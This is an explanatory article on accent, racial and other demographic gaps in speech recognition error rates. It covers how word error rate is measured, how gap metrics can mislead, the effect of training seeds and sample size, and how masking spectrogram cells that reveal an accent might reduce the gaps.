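# Reducing accent and other demographic gaps in speech recognition by changing the input or the training data, and the cost to overall accuracy

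## What is the gap, and what does it mean to intervene on the input?

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into written text. People use it to caption videos, take dictation, and operate phones and cars by voice. Recognisers usually make fewer mistakes on mainstream American English than on African American, Scottish or Singaporean English, and some tests also find differences in accuracy between women and men or between age groups. Engineers can try to reduce these gaps by redesigning the recogniser or by intervening on its input. An input-level intervention keeps the recogniser's design and changes the sound recording, the numerical representation of the sound that the recogniser works from, or the collection of recordings that it learns from.

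### From sound wave to transcript

A microphone turns the changing air pressure of speech into a list of numbers. Whisper, a family of speech recognisers from OpenAI, uses 16,000 of these numbers for each second of sound. It measures the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, then moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and repeats the measurement (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The bands follow the Mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human listeners perceive pitch.

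The result is a spectrogram, a grid in which each cell holds the energy in one frequency band at one moment. Whisper processes a recording in 30-second segments, each represented by a grid of 80 frequency bands by 3,000 time steps. A vowel appears as a few horizontal stripes of high energy, at frequencies that differ from vowel to vowel. An "s" appears as a patch of energy at high frequencies. When a speaker pronounces a vowel differently, its stripes shift in frequency, so the same cells carry information about both the accent and the words.

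Two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, turn the spectrogram grid into text. In the notation of *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025), the encoder converts the spectrogram A into a set of internal numbers, h = E(A). The decoder then produces the transcript piece by piece, giving every possible next piece a probability P(next piece | pieces so far, h, c), where c is a short set of instructions such as the language. Because the decoder uses the earlier words as well as the sound, a familiar phrase can make up for an unclear syllable, but one wrong word can also lead to another.

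Some recognisers take the raw waveform as input instead of a spectrogram, so methods that edit spectrograms can't be applied to them. One example is wav2vec 2.0, another common starting point for research. It is trained first on recordings without transcripts, then fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, chosen set) on recordings with transcripts.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). Software lines up the recogniser's transcript with a human one and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N for the number of words actually spoken,

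WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, give a real example. A Vietnamese speaker of English read a sentence of nine words, and MMS, a recogniser that the company Meta built for more than a thousand languages, produced this:

| Spoken | without | – | a | doubt | some | of | them | have | dinner | engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
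| Transcript | wit | dou | a | doubt | some | of | them | hapdiner | – | engagements |
| Error | S | I | | | | | | S | D | |

Two substitutions, one insertion and one deletion make four errors. Divided by the nine words in the reference transcript, that is a WER of 44%. An older version of Whisper got every word of the same recording right. It also wrote a capital letter and a comma, which would have counted as errors if researchers did not first strip such formatting from both transcripts. Radford and colleagues found that removing differences of style reduced WER by up to half on some datasets.

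*Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) defines the word error rate for a whole test set as the total number of errors in all sentences divided by the total number of words. Long sentences therefore count more than short ones. Insertions can push the rate for a sentence above 100%. Every word counts equally, so missing "not" raises the rate as much as missing "the".

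The gap between groups is the WER of the worst-served group minus that of the best-served, in percentage points. If one group has a WER of 35% and the other 19%, the gap is 16 points.

### The recordings behind the numbers

A WER measures a recogniser's errors on a particular set of recordings, and research on accents often uses the same few sets. LibriSpeech, available from the speech-data site OpenSLR, contains about 1,000 hours of English from audiobooks read by volunteers. *Common Voice* (2019) describes a project in which volunteers read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings. The project began with English in 2017 and opened to any language a year later. L2-ARCTIC, according to its documentation from Texas A&M University, contains 27.1 hours of English from 24 non-native speakers, balanced by gender and first language. The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus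 (EdAcc) contains almost 40 hours of video calls between friends, who described their own accents in more than 40 ways.

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues, 2023) reports that its WER was 2.7% on the cleaner part of LibriSpeech and 19.7% on EdAcc. Accent accounts for only part of that difference, because the speakers in EdAcc are friends chatting over a video link, who interrupt each other and break off sentences, unlike the audiobook readers in LibriSpeech.

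### Accent, dialect and demographic group

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, including its rhythm and melody as well as its vowels and consonants, that varies by region or social group. A dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. For example, "He a pastor", from an interview with a speaker of African American Vernacular English, differs from "he's a pastor" in grammar, and one person could say either in the same accent. Race, gender, age, nationality and first language describe the speaker rather than the speech. People learn to talk from those around them, so these traits correlate with accent, but only loosely.

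*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) shows how much speech and error rates vary among Black speakers. Its Black interviewees came from three places, and a linguist counted the features of African American Vernacular English in 150 clips. There were 0.19 features per word in Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, New York. The recognisers' median error rates fell in the same order: 38%, 31% and 20%. White interviewees in two Californian places had medians of 18% and 15%. The Black speakers from Rochester therefore had error rates much closer to those of the white Californians than to those of the Black speakers from Princeville, but an intervention that sorted recordings by race would have grouped Rochester with Princeville.

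Everyone who speaks a language speaks it with an accent, so it is also a mistake to divide speakers into those with an accent and those without. In *Speaking of accent*, Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) reviewed 22 papers from 2022 on speech technology that mentioned accent or dialect. Six described some speakers as having no accent. Twenty assumed a standard accent, and 17 of those never named it. Ten papers sorted speakers by region or nationality, eight into native and non-native, four by first language and two by race, and some used more than one scheme. "Accented speech" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers that report better recognition of it.

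A recogniser's standard accent is the one that dominates its training data and the benchmarks developers test it on, which does not make it more correct than other accents.

Prinos and colleagues point out that listeners have accents too, which most of the field ignores. Someone who rarely hears Jamaican English will make more mistakes in transcribing it, and a recogniser trained on those transcripts will learn the mistakes. More recordings of a group will not help much if the transcripts are poor.

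Even careful accent labels are coarse. For EdAcc, a linguist merged descriptions such as "Scottish (Fife)" into "Scottish English". Sanabria and colleagues stress that the labels are not definitive, because accent is a matter of identity as well as sound.

### How large the gap is, and whether it is closing

The best-known measurement comes from Koenecke and colleagues, who ran 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched the clips by length and by the speaker's age and gender. Averaged over the five systems, WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser was the most accurate, with rates of 27% and 15%. Average WER was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women. If a transcript with half its words wrong is considered useless,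 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of white speakers produced useless transcripts.

To test whether the gap came from word choice, Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, such as "and my mother was a". For most of the systems, the error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high. Much of the problem therefore lies in the sound, which an input-level method can change. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, likewise found disparities in two models that output phonetic symbols instead of words, although men and women had similar error rates in three of the four datasets they compared. Their evidence is weaker because software generated the "correct" pronunciations from spelling, so a regional vowel could count as an error even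 when the model had transcribed it accurately.

In the 2020 study, the white speakers lived in California and the Black speakers in the East, so region may explain some of the difference, as its authors acknowledge. Clips from one person also resemble each other, so treating them as independent can make a chance difference look significant. Liu and colleagues simulated this with 100 speakers in each group, strong variation between speakers and no true difference between the groups. The usual test gave a significant result in 43% of runs, when it should have done so in 5%. This error is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points, but it could easily explain a gap of one or two points measured on a few dozen speakers.

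The commercial systems of 2020 are out of date, and many engineers expected the gap to shrink as models grew. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) argues that a model trained on enough varied audio becomes robust to accents and background noise without a carefully chosen dataset. Metzger and colleagues tested whether this has happened by running 16 recognisers, released between 2021 and 2025 by developers including OpenAI, Meta, Google, NVIDIA and Alibaba, on eight datasets from four collections of accented English. None of the developers had used these datasets in their published evaluations. For each dataset, Metzger and colleagues measured the gap as the difference in average WER between a standard accent, either mainstream US or southern British English, and the accent with the highest average WER.

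The average gap over the period ranged from 9 points, for Irish English against southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English against mainstream US English in readings from *The Little Prince*. To look for a trend, Metzger and colleagues correlated the systems' order of release with the size of the gap. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. Only two datasets showed a statistically significant decline: OpenSLR-83, a collection of British and Irish accents (−0.75), and L2-ARCTIC (−0.60). But on L2-ARCTIC, the system that did best on Vietnamese English still left a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR-83, the gap widened again over the latest releases, and the newest system was back at the average for the whole period.

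Progress was uneven because new systems were sometimes much worse than old ones, mainly on minority accents. On one list of sentences, WER for speakers whose first language was Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda, was 65 points higher with MMS than with the second large version of Whisper, an earlier system. Metzger and colleagues averaged the increase in WER over every pair of systems in which the later one did worse. On L2-ARCTIC, the average increase was 11.4 points for Vietnamese English and 3.9 for mainstream US English. The increase was larger for the minority accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. A likely reason is that developers seldom test their systems on a range of accents. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports used material that took account of accent diversity.

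The comparison cannot show why this happened, because different teams built the systems from different data and for different purposes. MMS in particular was designed to cover more languages, so its poor results on English are weak evidence about the effect of scale. The figures also describe the worst case, because they use the accent with the highest average error; most accents had smaller gaps. Some groups are tiny, and the US comparison for spontaneous speech in L2-ARCTIC is a single recording by one of the paper's authors. With 16 systems, a correlation must reach roughly 0.5 to be significant, so the study supports the claim that the gap has not fallen reliably, but it could have missed a moderate decline.

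*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison of current models. The team, from the speech company AppTek, commissioned new role-played customer calls in 14 English accents, with 10 to 16 speakers in each, and ran 12 open models on them under one protocol. Averaged over the models, WER was 6.2% for Australian English, 7.1% for general American, 10.1% for African American, 14.1% for Scottish and 14.8% for Singaporean. Australian English may have had the lowest WER only because of which ten people took part, but the group that models recognize best need not be the one with the standard accent.

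Beck and colleagues conclude that better average accuracy does not automatically make a model robust to accents. Their figures only partly support this. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest average WER (8.3%) and the smallest gap (6.4 points), while Whisper large-v2 had the highest average (16.0%) and the largest gap (23.7 points). Better recognisers have narrowed the gap in percentage points, but in all 12 models the worst-served accent still had more than twice the error rate of the best-served one.

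### What the errors cost

Small transcription errors can change a medical record. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical studies, reports that recognisers from Google and Amazon got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time. These sounds can be a patient's yes and no. Doctors interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* named accent as one cause of the mistakes they had to correct.

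Employers use software that scores job interviews from automatic transcripts. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, one vendor reported a WER below 10% for English speakers in the United States and 12% to 22% for non-native speakers from other countries. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a test-taker's first language affects scores on automated speaking tests, which can decide admissions and scholarships. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that not being understood made African American users feel like outsiders.

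### Where one can intervene

There are four places to change the input on the path from sound to transcript. Two other kinds of change fall just outside that path but are useful for comparison.

| Place | What changes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The waveform, for example its pitch or speed, or the accent of the voice | In training, in use, or both |
| Spectrogram | Chosen cells of the grid; masking sets them to zero | In training, in use, or both |
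| Added input | An accent label, or a set of numbers describing the accent, goes in beside the speech | In training and in use |
| Training mix | How often each group's recordings appear (resampling), or how heavily their errors count (reweighting) | In training only |
| *Comparison:* internal representations | The numbers inside the model, after the encoder has begun its work | In training, in use, or both |
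| *Comparison:* training objective | The rule that scores the model's output while it learns | In training only |

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Reweighting alters a calculation inside training, but counting a recording twice has much the same effect as including it twice, so reweighting belongs with the training mix. A new term in the objective, such as a penalty when the speaker's accent can be predicted from the model's internal representations, has no equivalent change to the recordings. *ACES* (2026) changes a model's internal representations along an "accent subspace", the directions in which accents differ, to test how far those directions account for the disparity in errors.

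The first two places share a difficulty, which Lin and colleagues trace to the way speech fuses accent, speaker identity and words across time and frequency. The cells that reveal how someone pronounces the vowel in "sheep" also distinguish the word from "ship", so a mask that removes information about the accent may also remove information needed to recognize the word. By contrast, an editor can delete a revealing word from a text or crop a face out of a photograph and leave the rest intact.

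Adding accent information as a separate input avoids this loss because it leaves the speech unchanged. However, either users must state their accent or another model must guess it, and the guess can be wrong. Changing the training mix requires nothing from users, but if the total amount of training data stays fixed, including more recordings of one group means including fewer of another.

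## How can a narrower gap mislead?

A method that helps one group of speakers may make recognition less accurate for another, and a single figure for the gap does not show which group's results changed. Researchers measure the gap in several ways, and in the same experiment it can narrow by one measure and widen by another. The gap can also change for reasons unrelated to the method, such as a lucky training run, a few unusual speakers or a better microphone.

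### Measures that disagree

Let w be the WER of one group and W the WER over the whole test set. The common measures are:

- **Plain difference:** the measure used so far, the highest w minus the lowest.
- **Worst-to-best ratio:** the highest w divided by the lowest w. A ratio of 1 means equal error rates.
- **Normalised gap:** the plain difference divided by W.
- **Worst-group WER:** the highest w, whatever the other groups' rates are.
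- **Average over groups:** the sum of the groups' rates divided by the number of groups. Every group counts equally here, whereas in W every word counts equally, so the groups with the most speech dominate.

Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 5% for group A and 15% for group B, and each group spoke half the words in the test. Engineers try two methods of narrowing the gap.

| | Before | After method X | After method Y |
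|---|---|---|---|
| WER, group A | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| WER, group B (worst-served) | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Plain difference | 10 points | 8 points | 6 points |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Overall WER | 10% | 6% | 12% |
| Normalised gap | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Method X reduces errors for both groups, but whether it narrows the gap depends on the measure. In every 100 words, group A's errors fall from 5 to 2 and group B's from 15 to 10. The difference between the groups therefore shrinks from 10 errors to 8. But the ratio of group B's errors to group A's rises from 3 to 5, because group A lost 60% of its errors and group B only a third. The ratio of correct words moves closer to equality, from 1.12 (95/85) to 1.09 (98/90).

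Method Y adds four errors per 100 words for group A and doesn't change group B's error rate. The difference, the ratio and the normalised gap all improve and look better than under method X. Only the worst-group WER, still 15%, and the overall WER, up from 10% to 12%, show that neither group gained.

The normalised gap also depends on each group's share of the words in the test set. If group A had spoken 90% of the words, the overall WER before either method would have been 6% and the normalised gap 1.7, even with the same WER for each group. A paper that claims to have narrowed a gap should therefore report each group's WER before and after the change, along with the overall WER. Readers can calculate the other measures from these rates, but they cannot recover the rates from a ratio alone.

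The results in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) show such a disagreement. The paper tested two models on Fair-Speech, Meta's set of about 26,500 voice commands from 593 people in the United States. One model was trained on 29,800 hours of transcribed video, and the other, larger model on more than 2 million hours of data, most of it without human transcripts. With the larger model, WER was lower in all three income groups, and the gap between the worst and best groups narrowed from 3.1 percentage points to 1.9. As a share of the worst group's WER, however, the gap grew from 31% to 38%.

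The choice of reference group can also determine whether a gap appears to widen or narrow. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a Dutch recogniser on the speech of native adults, then trained it again with altered copies of the same recordings. On recordings of people talking to a machine, WER fell for all five groups they tested: native children, native teenagers, older adults, and non-native teenagers and adults. Native teenagers had the lowest WER of the five and improved the most, so the other groups' average gap from them grew from 13.2 to 18.7 points, while all five groups' average gap from native adults shrank from 25.5 to 21.5 points. Patel and colleagues recommend a relative measure of bias with the best-served group as the reference. By that measure, bias rose from 0.34 to 0.71 even though recognition improved for every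 group, which is a good reason to follow their other recommendation and report each group's WER as well.

A small ratio can also come from a recogniser that performs badly for everyone. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on Fair-Speech. A version of wav2vec 2.0 had the smallest ratio between ethnic groups, 1.58, with a WER of 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a larger ratio, 3.03, but would be far better for Black users because its WER was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

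### Levelling down

Method Y narrows the gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other, which is known as levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this is a predictable result of measuring fairness only as equality between groups. If engineers tune a system to equalise error rates, adding errors for group A achieves that just as well as removing errors for group B.

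Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses for one group that benefit no other group. But in a training set of fixed size, group B's gain may require group A's loss, and one has to weigh the two. Instead of equality, they propose a minimum standard that every group must reach. For a recogniser, this could be a ceiling on WER. With a ceiling of 10%, method X would pass and method Y would fail.

Levelling down, or narrowing the gap by making recognition worse for the better-served group, can have some benefit where people compete. If an employer uses software to rank candidates from their transcripts, each candidate has reason to care about errors in other people's transcripts as well as their own. But the extra errors also make the ranking a worse guide to who can do the job. People don't compete over captions or medical notes, so the added errors there only do harm.

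Levelling down is a particular risk for methods that remove part of the input. Ginjala and colleagues also tested their nine recognisers after setting 30% of each recording to zero. The ratio between ethnic groups fell in all nine, to between 36% and 79% of its original value, because they now transcribed every group poorly. The overall WER of Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the most accurate of them, rose from 4.7% to 33.9%.

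### The same recipe, trained again

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the recordings, which are set by a number called the seed. Training the same system with a different seed produces a different model. Studies of demographic gaps nearly always train each system only once. Any error bars they report usually come from resampling the test recordings, which shows how much the result depends on those recordings but not how much it would vary between training runs.

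Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured how the seed affects demographic gaps. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a recogniser in which a small network called a projector condenses the encoder's output into fewer units before a language model turns them into text. For comparison, they also varied how strongly the projector condenses the sound, using five settings from 168 units per 10 seconds of speech down to 63. Stronger compression gives the language model less detail, so they expected it to reduce accuracy most for the speakers the model already transcribed worst.

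They used six seeds, but not at every setting. Of the 14 training runs, five used the same seed, one at each compression setting, and six used the model's usual setting, one with each seed. One run belongs to both groups. Four more runs completed a grid of three seeds by three settings. Each run made one pass through 460 hours of clean LibriSpeech audiobooks, and only the seed and compression setting varied.

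On Fair-Speech, Black speakers had the highest WER at every compression setting. At the usual setting, their WER varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the conventional error bar for a single run spanned 1.76 points. In the balanced grid, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the normalised gap between ethnic groups, compression for 8.3%, and the interaction between the two for the rest. When Ginjala and colleagues randomly shuffled the seed labels, they got a result this strong about 1% of the time.

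In 23 of 30 combinations of a demographic trait and a disparity measure, the spread between seeds was larger than the spread between compression settings. But compression explained 87.5% of the variation in the normalised gap between men and women, and 90.8% of the variation in the normalised gap between age groups.

The usual check, testing the models on LibriSpeech recordings left out of training, would not have caught the bad runs. The six models' WERs on those recordings were within 0.04 points of each other, but on Common Voice they differed by as much as 8.57 points. The model with the lowest WER on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer who chose by LibriSpeech score would have picked the worst model for a more varied group of speakers.

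From this spread, one can calculate how large a difference between two single runs must be before it means much. The standard deviation of the normalised ethnicity gap across seeds was 0.108. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so the threshold is

1.96 × √2 × 0.108 ≈ 0.30.

With an overall WER of 10%, a normalised gap of 0.30 corresponds to 3 percentage points, so two systems trained once each, with gaps of 8 and 6 points, might differ only by chance. The threshold for the worst-to-best ratio was 0.77 between ethnic groups and 3.38 between accents on Common Voice. The accent threshold should be interpreted cautiously, because some seeds made the recogniser worse overall and also raised the ratio (its correlation with overall WER was 0.94).

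The seed's effect weakened when 500 hours of harder LibriSpeech recordings were added, bringing the training set to 960 hours. The spread from changing the seed then exceeded the spread from compression in only 6 of the 30 combinations, and detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ethnicity ratio took one run per system instead of five. Ginjala and colleagues therefore limit their main result to 460 hours. But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the seed's effect had grown between 100 and 460 hours of clean speech. It also grew when they trained for three passes instead of one.

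They tested one family of models, in English, and based their thresholds on six seeds. A larger model of the same family, run with three seeds, showed the same pattern, with a spread of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. All the runs began from the same trained weights, so results could vary more when training from scratch, where the starting weights are also random. The figure of 0.30 therefore can't be assumed to hold for other recognisers, and each study needs repeated runs of its own. This is feasible, at least for a large company. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on each of 19 languages in *WAXAL*, a collection of speech in African languages. They repeated each combination at least three times, for 192 runs in all, and reported the spread.

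### Too few speakers

A test set is a sample of people, and a small sample can misrepresent a group. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ².

Here δ is the difference in WER to be detected, and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers of the same group. The constants z₁ and z₂ set the tolerated risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference. With the usual values of 1.96 and 0.84, a σ of 15 points and a δ of 10 points, the formula gives about 35 speakers per group. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of δ, so detecting a difference of 2 points with the same σ would take about 880 speakers per group.

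Recording more sentences from each person does not solve this, because it makes that person's WER more exact but does not reduce the differences between people, which σ measures. Many test sets have far fewer speakers than they need. Fair-Speech is large for the field, yet it has only 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers and 22 Pacific Islanders. Small groups also inflate the gap, because the plain difference and the ratio use only the highest and lowest group error rates, and a group of 17 people is more likely than a group of 180 to have an extreme rate by chance.

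Testing the same speakers before and after an intervention requires fewer people than testing separate groups, because each speaker serves as their own control. The number needed then depends on how much the benefit varies from speaker to speaker. If only four speakers are tested, improvement in all four is still weak evidence that everyone who shares their accent would benefit.

LibriSpeech has two standard test sets, one of 40 speakers and one of 33. Liu and colleagues found that men's WER was 0.86 times women's in the first set and 1.34 times women's in the second. Both differences were significant under the usual statistical test, although they point in opposite directions. Neither was significant when Liu and colleagues allowed for variation between speakers.

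Their method is a regression on the number of errors in each recording:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other traits.

The speaker effect accounts for the tendency of one person's recordings to be recognised similarly well or badly, so the results of a few hard-to-recognise people are no longer mistaken for a group difference. Herron and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution, which is to calculate each speaker's error rate and then average over speakers, so that people who talk more don't count for more.

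They also suggest leaving out extreme speakers, and in their own analysis they drop anyone more than three standard deviations from the mean. That makes sense if a faulty microphone caused the errors. It is riskier in a study of which speakers the recogniser serves poorly, because the excluded speakers may be the ones the study is about. Reporting results with and without them would show whether leaving them out changes the findings.

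### When groups differ in more than one way

Demographic traits overlap, so a gap that appears to follow one trait may come from another. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, an outside factor, such as background noise, raised errors by about 11%. It affected 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's, and the groups were otherwise identical. The usual test showed a significant gap between them in 83% of runs. Including the factor in the regression reduced false positives to about 5%.

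In the Fair-Speech dataset, a gap between two groups can partly reflect other differences between their speakers. In tests by Veliche and colleagues, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 7.9% for men and 3.9% for women, and 6.1% for native speakers of English and 3.8% for non-native speakers. Black speakers have the highest error rates in the dataset, and many more of their recordings come from men than from women, so the gap between men and women may partly reflect race. An engineer who took the WERs at face value would collect more recordings of men and native speakers.

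Herron and colleagues reanalysed the dataset with three recognisers, comparing only groups that matched in every recorded trait except one. The overall differences between men and women and between age groups disappeared, while Black speakers still had higher error rates and white speakers lower ones. Among native speakers of English, only Black speakers had clearly worse results. Veliche and colleagues had found that the difference between men and women remained significant after allowing for variation between speakers, but their model did not include ethnicity.

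With the small version of Whisper, speakers aged 31 to 45 had a WER of 12.5%, compared with 6.7% for those aged 23 to 30 and 5.1% for those aged 46 to 65. Voices change little in middle age, so a difference this large suggests that the groups differ in something besides age. Herron and colleagues propose using such comparisons as a routine check on a dataset.

Matching speakers on more traits divides them into smaller groups, which brings back the problem of sample size. Finding no significant difference between small matched groups is also weaker evidence than directly showing that the groups are equal.

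Groups can also differ in what they talk about. Ginjala and colleagues attribute differences between groups on Fair-Speech to sound alone because, they say, everyone read the same sentences. But Veliche and colleagues, who collected the recordings, report that speakers answered broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, in their own words. Names of songs and friends are hard to recognise, and groups may differ in the names they use. A study of pronunciation should match the words across groups, but a study of how well a voice assistant serves people should let them say what they normally would.

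### Familiar voices and familiar sentences

If the same person appears in both the training and test recordings, a model can do well by learning that person's voice. *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (He and Beigi, 2026) measured this effect in accent identification, using L2-ARCTIC, which has only four speakers for each first language. The classifier was 100% accurate when all the speakers appeared in both training and test, but only 81.4% accurate when it was trained on three speakers of each accent and tested on the fourth.

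The experiment tested accent identification, not word recognition, so it doesn't measure how much having the same speakers in the training and test data would lower WER. It is directly relevant to any intervention that relies on an accent classifier, for example to decide which parts of a spectrogram to hide. It also shows how a gap could narrow without any benefit to the wider group. If engineers fine-tune a recogniser on four Vietnamese speakers and test it on other recordings of the same four, the improvement may be limited to those four people.

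Sentences can also leak from the training set into the test set. In the predefined split of *Neyshekar* (2026), a collection of Persian speech, 63.8% of the test recordings repeat a sentence from the training set. A recogniser that has memorised such a sentence can transcribe it correctly even if it processes the audio poorly. The collection therefore includes a separate test set of 777 recordings whose sentences are not in the training set.

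### Accents and microphones

Even with new speakers and new sentences, an accent label may reflect something other than accent, such as recording conditions. *The "Sprekend Nederland" project and its application to accent location* (Van Leeuwen and Orr, 2016) describes an earlier experiment on VoxForge, a public collection of recordings. A classifier identified speakers' accents perfectly from one second of silence in each recording. Silence has no accent, so the classifier must have picked up regional differences in equipment or recording settings.

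This danger is common because few collections cover many accents, so researchers combine several. *AccentCL* (2026) points out that these collections often differ in recording conditions, speakers and procedures. If all the Scottish speakers come from one collection and all the Indian speakers from another, the effect of accent can't be separated from the effect of recording conditions. He and Beigi found that a public classifier with an accuracy of 99.8% on L2-ARCTIC reached only 44.5% on other collections. Models they trained only on the other collections scored below 17% on L2-ARCTIC, about chance for its six accents.

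Speaking style causes similar confusion. Lin and colleagues report that women in broadcast collections appear more often in formal, scripted settings and men in spontaneous conversation. A method that improves the recognition of spontaneous speech would then seem to help men. Similarly, a method that appears to remove accent may remove only the sound of a cheap microphone, and the main experiment on masking accent cues may have the same problem.

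Researchers can test for this by training an accent classifier on the silent parts of the recordings, which should fail if the recordings differ only in speech. They can also record every group with the same equipment, or compare groups within one collection. For readers, the most practical test is whether the gap also narrows in a second collection, recorded by other people in other conditions. If it does, the equipment used for the first collection is an unlikely explanation.

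### A checklist for mitigation claims

- **Group rates:** What was the WER of each group, and the overall WER, before and after?
- **Who gained:** Did the worst-served group's WER fall, or did only the better-served group's WER rise?
- **Measure:** Which measure of the gap does the claim use, with which reference group, and would another measure reverse the verdict?
- **Training runs:** How many seeds did the researchers use, and is the improvement larger than the spread between them?
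- **Speakers:** How many people are in each group, and do the error bars allow for differences between people?
- **Leakage:** Do any speakers or sentences appear in both training and test?
- **Confounding:** Do the groups also differ in microphone, collection, topic or another demographic trait, and does the gain hold on a second collection?

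## Can accent cues be masked out of the spectrogram?

Sameti and colleagues (2025) tried to make Whisper less sensitive to accent by masking, or zeroing, the spectrogram cells that best reveal it. They trained a classifier to identify accents, found the cells that most influenced its predictions, and masked many of them in extra copies of the training recordings. After fine-tuning with these copies, Whisper made fewer errors on accented speech in English and Persian. Hiding accent cues may not have caused the improvement, because masking random parts of the spectrogram also makes recognisers more accurate, especially on speech that is hard to recognise.

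### Random masks

Masking was already a common training technique. *SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) used it to get more out of a fixed set of recordings. Each time a recording comes up in training, the method sets a random number of neighbouring frequency bands to zero for the whole recording. It also sets every band to zero for a random number of consecutive time steps, and it applies time warping, which stretches one part of the recording and compresses another. The stronger of the two settings for LibriSpeech applies two frequency masks and two time masks. Each frequency mask covers up to 27 of the 80 bands, and each time mask covers up to 100 time steps, or one second at the usual 10 milliseconds per step.

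Masking sets a cell to zero, which is the average value in these spectrograms, so a masked cell is uninformative and differs from silence, which has an unusually low value. The same is roughly true of Whisper, because Radford and colleagues scale its input to between −1 and 1 with a mean near zero.

Without masks, a large network can fit its training recordings so closely that it does worse on new ones. Random masks make this harder because the network cannot depend on any one frequency band or moment. Park and colleagues found that, with masking, their networks no longer fitted even the training recordings closely, and that larger networks and longer training then improved results further.

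With the largest network tested and a fixed training schedule, the stronger setting lowered WER from 4.3% to 3.2% on LibriSpeech's cleaner test set and from 12.9% to 7.7% on its harder one. Most of the benefit came from the masks. In a smaller network with the milder setting, removing the frequency masks raised WER on the harder set by 1.0 point and removing the time masks raised it by 0.9, while removing time warping raised it by only 0.1.

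The difference between the two test sets shrank from 8.6 points to 4.5, and the ratio from 3.0 to 2.4, although SpecAugment uses no information about the speakers. Random masks can therefore narrow a gap, so a method that chooses its masks by accent has to do better than random masking.

In *Data augmentation using prosody and false starts to recognize non-native children's speech* (2020), doubling the training data by adding copies masked with SpecAugment improved recognition, but quadrupling it gave worse results.

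### Finding the cells that reveal an accent

Sameti and colleagues used an accent classifier to choose where to put the masks. The classifier takes a spectrogram and gives each accent a score. To find the spectrogram cells that contributed to a score, they used a technique that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed for image classifiers.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors called filters over their input. Filter k produces a map, Aₖ, with high values wherever its pattern occurs, for example wherever a stripe of energy rises in frequency. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight that measures how much its pattern contributes to the score y for a particular accent:

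αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

The sum runs over all Z positions in the map. The term ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is a gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the value at position (i, j) increases slightly. If αₖ is positive, the pattern counts in favour of the accent. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps to obtain a heatmap:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)).

The heat is zero wherever the total is negative, meaning the patterns there are evidence against the accent. Software then enlarges the heatmap to the size of the spectrogram. It must also scale the values to a range of 0 to 1 so that fixed thresholds make sense.

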